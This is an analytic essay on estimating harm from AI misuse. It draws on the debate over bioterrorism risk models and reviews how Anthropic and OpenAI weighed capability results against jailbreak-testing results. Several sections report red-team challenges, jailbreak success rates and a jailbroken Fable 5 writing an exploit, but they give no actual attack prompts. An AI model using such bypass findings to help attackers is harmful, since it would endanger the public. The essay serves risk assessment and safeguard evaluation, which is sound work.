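The fullest debate about whether attackers adapt comes from research on terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents. It divided an attack into 17 stages, including the choice of target and agent and the opportunities for authorities to intervene. Experts estimated the probabilities at each stage, and a computer multiplied them along every path through the stages and combined the results with the expected deaths.

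A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It criticised mathematical mistakes and models that were far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the department's assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like valve failures. The committee wrote that, in the assessment, the probability of terrorists choosing an attack didn't depend on how much damage the attack would do. It thought the analysis should produce this probability instead of taking it from experts at the start.

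DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a reply to a draft of the review. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered how terrorists think and what they want. It also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed attackers always know which choice will do the most damage. That assumption is unrealistic for biological attacks, which involve many complicated steps whose effects even the government can't always predict. In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the method in *Risk Analysis*, arguing that a probability about terrorists depends on the analyst's current knowledge, just as a probability about an earthquake does.

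*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read a risk assessment and change their plans. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He therefore chooses the middle one, and the attacks the experts ranked as most likely have a probability of zero.

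Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike city A, with a 30% chance of success, or city B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either. The obvious choice is to defend B. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their figures:

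| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would succeed. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is to defend both cities lightly.

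Past success rates can mislead as well. In invented data from the same paper, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%. But B worked better for both elite attackers (91% compared with 50%) and ordinary ones (10% compared with 5%). Type A looked more successful only because nearly all the elite attackers chose it. A defender who protected against A would push attackers towards B, which works better for both groups. A developer's records of jailbreak attempts could mislead in the same way if skilled and unskilled users prefer different techniques.

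Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations he had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples, and added that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

For AI misuse, each side is right about different terms. A novice can't tell in advance which laboratory step he will fail, so, as DHS would say, an expert's estimate of his chance of success is a reasonable input. But he can easily find out whether a jailbreak produces an answer, compare several companies' models, and read what each developer publishes about its safeguards. Brown and Cox's objection therefore applies most strongly to the number of attempts, the choice of model and the bypass probability.

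Suppose that in one year 100 people look for a jailbreak so that a model will help them commit a crime, and only the five who find one go ahead. The police count five attempts. An analyst who multiplies those five attempts by a red team's bypass probability of 5% concludes that 0.25 attackers a year get the model's help, when the true number is five. The formula would give the right answer if N were the 100 people who looked for a jailbreak, or if b were the bypass probability among those who went ahead, which is 100%.

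### Long chains and cautious guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any event look improbable. Someone lists many steps that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities. The result is tiny, but often only because of the method.

People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, even to steps that are nearly certain. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole attack has a 60% chance. An analyst who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 11%.

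People also forget that an attacker who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages for three steps gives a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The true figure is 36.5%, because 90% of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled and will probably pass the other two.

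The third mistake is to overlook other routes. If an attacker has three independent ways to reach a goal, each with an 11% chance of working, and has time to try them all, the chance that at least one works is about 30%. A chain can also include an unnecessary step. For example, an attacker who can use an equally capable open-weight model doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards.

Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had all served on the review committee, made a similar complaint about the 2006 assessment in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They argued that experts using the method before September 2001 would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center being chosen as the target and another to planes being chosen as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the threat look insignificant.

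This argument is only partly right. A particular attack can be very unlikely in advance even when an attack of some kind is likely, and an event tree accounts for this by adding up the probabilities of all its paths. According to the National Research Council, the tree for one agent had 192,928 paths. Small probabilities for single paths lead to an underestimate only if the tree leaves out important paths or if the experts don't give higher probabilities to the attacks that would serve terrorists best. The council's committee thought the experts had made the second mistake.

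Short chains of probabilities are less prone to the fallacy. Righetti uses one estimate of the share of people who could do all the laboratory work, rather than a separate guess for each procedure. SaferAI's cyberattack models are more prone to it because they have more steps and most follow a single planned route. Analysts can check a long chain by asking experts for the final probability directly. If the two answers differ greatly, the chain may be missing a route, or the experts may not have thought carefully about the steps.

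Multiplying cautious estimates causes the opposite error. In the earlier extortion example, the capable model with strong safeguards adds $5 million of harm a year. If a careful developer doubles each of the four terms to be safe, the estimate rises to $80 million. That is close to the $90 million for the same model with weak safeguards, so the safeguards appear to make little difference. It's better to use a best estimate and a range for every term and add the safety margin once, at the end.

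### How errors combine

Suppose a product has five terms, and the estimate of each is probably within a factor of three of the true value. If all five estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out. For lognormal errors, which are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the product is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. More generally, if every pair of errors has the correlation ρ on that scale, the factor is

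3^√(5 + 20ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Uncertainty in either direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times |
| 0.25 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 70 times |
| 1 | 243 times |

An estimate of $5 million a year would range from $430,000 to $58 million if the errors in the multiplied terms were independent, and from $21,000 to $1.2 billion if they were perfectly correlated.

Errors in misuse estimates are unlikely to be independent. Someone who overestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably also overestimate the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. SaferAI's simulation partly allows for this by using one expert's answers at a time.

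Setting every term at its upper limit is also misleading, because the resulting product, 243 times the estimate, is very unlikely to be reached. If the threefold ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are independent, there is a 5% chance that the true product is more than 12 times the estimate, and only about a one in 8,500 chance that it is more than 243 times the estimate.

Righetti's results are about as uncertain as those in the independent case. His 90% interval for yearly deaths without AI extends roughly 15-fold in either direction. He also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism and on laboratory accidents have reached very different conclusions from similar models.

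Expected harm is a mean, so it's even more sensitive to correlation than the range is. With five threefold 90% intervals, the mean is about three times the central estimate if the errors are independent, but about 260 times if they're perfectly correlated. The second figure is too high because a probability can't exceed 100%, but expected harm calculated from such wide ranges still depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the extreme cases.

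### How the forecasts turned out

Later events have tested a few of the judgements that go into these products. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey underestimated AI's progress, expecting it to match the best team of virologists more than five years later than it did. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. Before seeing the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three tasks:

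| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert was between the other two groups. The virologists did worst despite knowing the work best, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups may be partly chance.

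Assuming a threefold error is not pessimistic, because the median forecast of success with AI was five times the rate observed in the trial, and the median forecast without AI was nearly twice the observed rate. The medians also implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial found no uplift. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

If an analyst estimating risk underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much those scores help in the laboratory, the two errors would partly cancel out, but only by luck. Correcting only the forecast of test scores would then make the estimate worse, because the analyst would still be assuming that high scores mean large uplift.

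Forecasts of the final harm are much harder to check. In the first survey, the middle half of all the estimates of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If no outbreak happens that year, either figure could still be right. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty left their estimates unchanged, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The forecasters agreed more closely the second time, but they had also seen each other's answers, so their agreement isn't good evidence of accuracy.

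Forecasts of trial results are more useful for learning which forecasters have good judgement. The forecasters now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% if it does so in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has tended to improve on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. Repeated trials would show whether the same is true in the laboratory.

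### When an uncertain product is still useful

The best defence of multiplying uncertain terms is that nobody can avoid judging whether a model's added harm is acceptable. A developer that releases the model has in effect decided that it is, whether or not anyone wrote down the terms. An explicit estimate lets other people see which term they disagree about. Righetti offers an online version of his model for this purpose and lets readers enter their own assumptions.

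An explicit model can be worse than an informal judgement if people trust it too much, or if they use it to put all their defences in the wrong place. Parnell and colleagues complained of an illusion of precision in the 2006 assessment, which used more than 5,000 distinct probabilities for each agent. Few readers could have found the doubtful ones. The argument for explicit models is much more convincing for a model with six terms than for one with thousands.

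Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. If two AI models face the same attackers, and a successful attack does the same damage with either, the number of attempts and the harm per success cancel out:

risk of model 1 / risk of model 2 = (b₁ × uplift₁) / (b₂ × uplift₂)

If each of the four remaining terms is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or 9. A model that looks 20 times as dangerous as another is very probably more dangerous, but if it looks only four times as dangerous, the order could easily be wrong. Errors that affect both models equally, such as a grader missing a third of all successful jailbreaks, also cancel out.

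The comparison is less useful for predicting the effect of a new safeguard. If attackers can choose between the models, strengthening the safeguards on the more dangerous one may lead them to use the other.

DHS defended its ranking of biological agents by pointing out that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the details of the method, but two analyses can agree because they share mistaken judgements. A ranking also can't show whether a risk is large enough to act on. DHS scaled its published results to add up to 1, and the National Research Council's committee complained that nobody could recover the expected number of deaths from them.

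Sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each term affects the answer, can also be useful when the total isn't. Suppose four terms are each uncertain by a factor of three and a fifth, perhaps the number of attackers, is uncertain by a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 57. Learning one of the first four terms exactly would reduce this only to 49, but narrowing the fifth term's uncertainty to a factor of three would reduce it to 12. The developer would therefore learn more from better information about attackers than from another round of red-teaming. This conclusion requires only rough estimates of how uncertain each term is. But a sensitivity analysis can't reveal a route to harm that the model leaves out.

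Sometimes even the total is precise enough to show whether a risk is acceptable. In the extortion example, suppose again that the acceptable added harm is $2 million a year, and that each estimate could be 12 times too high or too low. The incapable model with strong safeguards, estimated at $50,000, would still be below the limit at 12 times that figure, and the capable model with weak safeguards, at $90 million, would still be above it at a twelfth. The capable model with strong safeguards, at $5 million, could be on either side.

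## How developers and regulators weigh the two findings

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has some results on what the model can do and some on how hard its safeguards are to bypass. In their main release decisions of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used the capability results to decide how strong the safeguards needed to be, then judged whether they were strong enough. They don't appear to have combined the two sets of results into an estimate of added harm to compare with a limit.

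### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections meant to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its safety policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also covers models for which the company has not ruled out this ability, so Anthropic could activate the protections without first confirming that a model had it.

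This rule is sensible when capability tests are uncertain. In the extortion example, a 10% chance that the evaluation was badly wrong raised the expected uplift nearly elevenfold. Leaving out a needed safeguard could contribute to a mass killing, which is worse than blocking some legitimate requests with an unnecessary one.

The policy requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but it doesn't say how often they may fail. Anthropic explains that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It therefore set itself the qualitative test of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way. It measures harm against what attackers could do with only the tools of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, Anthropic can't dismiss a danger just because a competitor's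 newer model poses it too.

Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and accurate.

### What the red-teaming showed

The main evidence from human participants came from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The average excludes the 335 who didn't get all eight answers, so a typical member of the group would probably have needed longer.

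The jailbroken answers were also less complete. Over the eight questions, they earned about 69% as many points for technical detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic describes the unprotected model's scores as consistently much higher, although the jailbroken answers did slightly better on one question. Jailbreaking reduced the detail by less than this gap suggests, because participants moved on as soon as an answer reached the pass mark.

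The challenge tested earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic planned to release. The released classifiers are smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to bypass. Anthropic compared an older system with the release candidate on attacks that had extracted at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older system, in which thousands of hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handle known attacks better, but weaker evidence about untried attacks.

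Anthropic also tested how quickly it could respond to new jailbreaks. It had a language model write variations on attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and testing it took one or two hours more, though deploying it could take days. On one set of biology questions, the share of requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

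### How Anthropic argued that this was enough

Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker could get sustained help. It thinks the most important is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It expects such jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because they are hard to find and it can fix them quickly.

This is the closest the report comes to a bypass probability, but its meaning depends on how the attacker works. Someone who needs help on 30 separate days would have to spread the project over 150 to 300 days, even if he used every day a jailbreak worked, while someone who can ask everything in one day only has to wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and that its protection is weaker in such cases.

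The other six routes include finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and stealing the model. Anthropic explains why it considers them unlikely but gives no probabilities. Even if each had only a 5% chance of being open to an attacker, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was open, assuming they were independent. The 5% is invented, but without some estimate a reader can't tell whether the remaining risk is negligible or just lower than before.

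### A trial with a working jailbreak

An appendix describes a small trial that measured capability and bypass together. Anthropic recruited 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It divided them into three equal groups:

- One group had only internet search.
- One also had a model without safeguards.
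- One had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak made by an expert red-teamer.

Participants could spend up to 16 hours on the task. Technical problems delayed the third group, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of two. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less helpful, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

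This design avoids multiplying two separately measured averages. The participants didn't have to find a jailbreak, so the trial measured how much uplift remained after someone had found one. Many of their requests would have counted as successes in an attack success rate.

With eight people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate uplift from the jailbreak. The finding that the jailbroken model was worse than the unprotected model is stronger, although the technical problems may account for part of the difference. The trial also measured written plans, not laboratory work.

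### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A year later, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much a single jailbreak mattered. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only trusted partners got access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 routes suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so according to Anthropic it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The danger was that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might give the public Mythos 5's abilities.

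Before release, the evidence on bypass was mostly reassuring. SC Media reports that an automated attack, which had up to 400 turns and could backtrack when blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. About 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced two jailbreaks, each working on only one task. However, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

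Export controls imposed three days after release led Anthropic to suspend both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. It is therefore unclear how officials weighed the jailbreak against what it allowed an attacker to do.

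Anthropic compared the jailbroken output with what attackers could already get. It reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, p₁ − p₀ was close to zero for this jailbreak, and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

An official could reply that a bypass found within three days suggests that worse ones exist, and that even a small chance of unlocking Mythos 5's abilities is unacceptable. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would practically halt new releases. Anthropic has the better argument about the Amazon report, if its tests were accurate. But the AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak was stronger evidence for caution, because it better indicated whether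 an attacker could reach the dangerous abilities.

Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also rejected harmless programming tasks more often. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the change inconvenienced users for little reduction in risk. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company gave no estimate of the risk before or after the change.

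Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved. The safety of that version depends less on refusals than on who uses it.

### Astra and selected testers

OpenAI made a similar distinction between users when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. As with ASL-3, the company strengthened protections when it only suspected that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical as one reason for urgent work on monitoring and containment.

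Further tests removed most of the doubt about capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

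The evidence on bypass was harder to interpret. Astra refused many more requests than Sol in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AI attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Those models' low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design, and the improvement may look larger than it is. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

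OpenAI also tested attackers who adapt over a conversation. If an attacker is allowed ten attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This reflects how a persistent attacker would behave better than a single-attempt refusal rate does. Both kinds of test leave out the classifiers that protect Astra in ordinary use, so neither measures how likely an attacker is to get past the whole system.

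OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses nearly the same words for models one level lower. The phrase doesn't establish how much risk may remain or how much harder a Critical model must be to jailbreak. But OpenAI specifies what the safeguards must robustly prevent, including the use of Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems.

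The public version refuses advanced cyber work. Fortune (2026) reports that full access went first to a small group that included the US government and people responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations.

The extortion example shows why restricting access can help. If the capable model had no safeguards for anyone, its 200 attackers would add $100 million of expected harm a year. If the public version lets only 5% of them through, that falls to $5 million. If one more extortionist a year steals a tester's account and gets unrestricted help, the total rises by $500,000 to $5.5 million. The testers' version has no refusals to bypass, but few attackers can reach it. This arrangement works only if the developer checks testers carefully and the testers protect their accounts.

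In November 2026, OpenAI restricted the more capable GPT-6 Cyber to customers in its Daybreak Red programme. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes extra identity checks, account security and monitoring. It also reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The formula H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D omits this drawback of restricting access. Defenders who find and fix flaws with a strong model reduce every attacker's chance of success, including those who never use AI.

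### Publishing results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if developers publish both kinds of evidence. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report the results of dangerous-capability tests run before safeguards are added, and of attacks on the finished model. The first results show what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak, a stolen copy or harmful fine-tuning, and the second show whether the safeguards work. A model that seems safe only because it is weak may have poor safeguards, and the same safeguards would be dangerous in a more capable successor.

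FAR.AI looked at seven models and systems available in early 2025. Only OpenAI's o1 came with detailed results of both kinds:

| Model or system | What the developer had reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Results before and after safeguards |
| OpenAI Deep Research | A "medium" risk rating, with a full report promised |
| Claude 3.5 | Capability results from a version that refused less |
| Gemini 1.5 | Results after safeguards only |
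| Llama 3.1 | A statement that Meta had found no meaningful uplift |
| Qwen 2.5 | Basic results after safeguards |
| DeepSeek R1 | No safety evaluation |

Reporting has improved since then, at least at the leading companies. Anthropic's ASL-3 report compares people using a safeguarded model with people using an unprotected one, and OpenAI published evidence on both Astra's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. But these examples don't show how often developers as a whole now report both.

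FAR.AI also tried the approach on four models, using chemistry questions to test knowledge and more openly dangerous versions of them to test compliance. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but got only 55% and 45% of the questions right. Neither test alone would have separated o1 from all the other models, since it scored like GPT-4o on knowledge and like Claude and Gemini on compliance.

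*Mind the Mitigation Gap* flagged models with over 60% accuracy and over 20% compliance. Only GPT-4o exceeded both thresholds, which the paper describes as arbitrary. The study measured the other models' compliance with dangerous requests asked in an ordinary way, so a low rate doesn't rule out a persistent attacker succeeding.

Detailed results could also help attackers choose a model. The public version of Anthropic's ASL-3 report omits information that might be useful to them. FAR.AI suggests developers could at least say whether a model exceeds a capability threshold set in advance, and give government institutes access to a version of the model without safeguards. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test each before release.

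### How far safety frameworks quantify risk

Companies' safety frameworks could specify in advance what combination of results would permit a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored those of twelve developers on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria most relevant to combining capability and bypass had these highest scores:

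| What the framework should do | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Describe, at least in words, the most risk the developer will accept | 75% (Meta) |
| Express that limit as probability and severity | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
| Set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | No more than 10% |
| Show that those safeguards meet the standard | 25% (six developers) |
| Show that capability and safeguard thresholds together keep risk within the limit | 50% (Google DeepMind) |

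A score of 10% means that a framework barely covers the subject. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. In the formula, this gives a value for D but no limit on H.

Some frameworks also let a developer relax its standards if competitors have weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Each model may then add little risk, but if every developer follows the rule, they can all weaken their safeguards together.

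The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do or how well they do it. A developer could therefore score badly despite careful private procedures, or score well while breaking its promises. The researchers work for SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and helped G42 write its framework, so readers may want to check the published reasons for each score. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

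Vague commitments in developers' risk management frameworks matter more now that laws refer to those frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. A regulator can check whether a company ran a promised test, but will find it much harder to prove that the company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

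### The case for judgement and the case for numbers

Anthropic relies on judgement mainly because nobody has good data on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It also argues that safeguards should be proportionate and improve with experience. If it had to block every conceivable route to misuse, or prove that its safeguards never failed, it would need extreme restrictions that added little safety. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may be practical while the science is uncertain, and that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability.

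Critics object when a developer doesn't state its limit on risk, because outsiders then can't argue about the limit or notice when the developer raises it. They want developers to state a limit, set measurable thresholds for capability and safeguards, and explain why meeting those thresholds keeps the risk below the limit.

Anthropic is right that a precise estimate would be misleading, but it could still state a limit or give a range. It already makes numerical judgements, such as how often it expects a universal jailbreak to be available. It could commit in advance to restricting the model if one were available more often than that. It currently says only that it would "consider costly remediations as needed".

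A badly chosen number could also do harm. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable standard. A developer could meet that standard by testing only old jailbreaks, or by allowing each attack a single try. A useful standard would also have to specify who attacks the model, for how long, and how much capability the model retains after the jailbreak.
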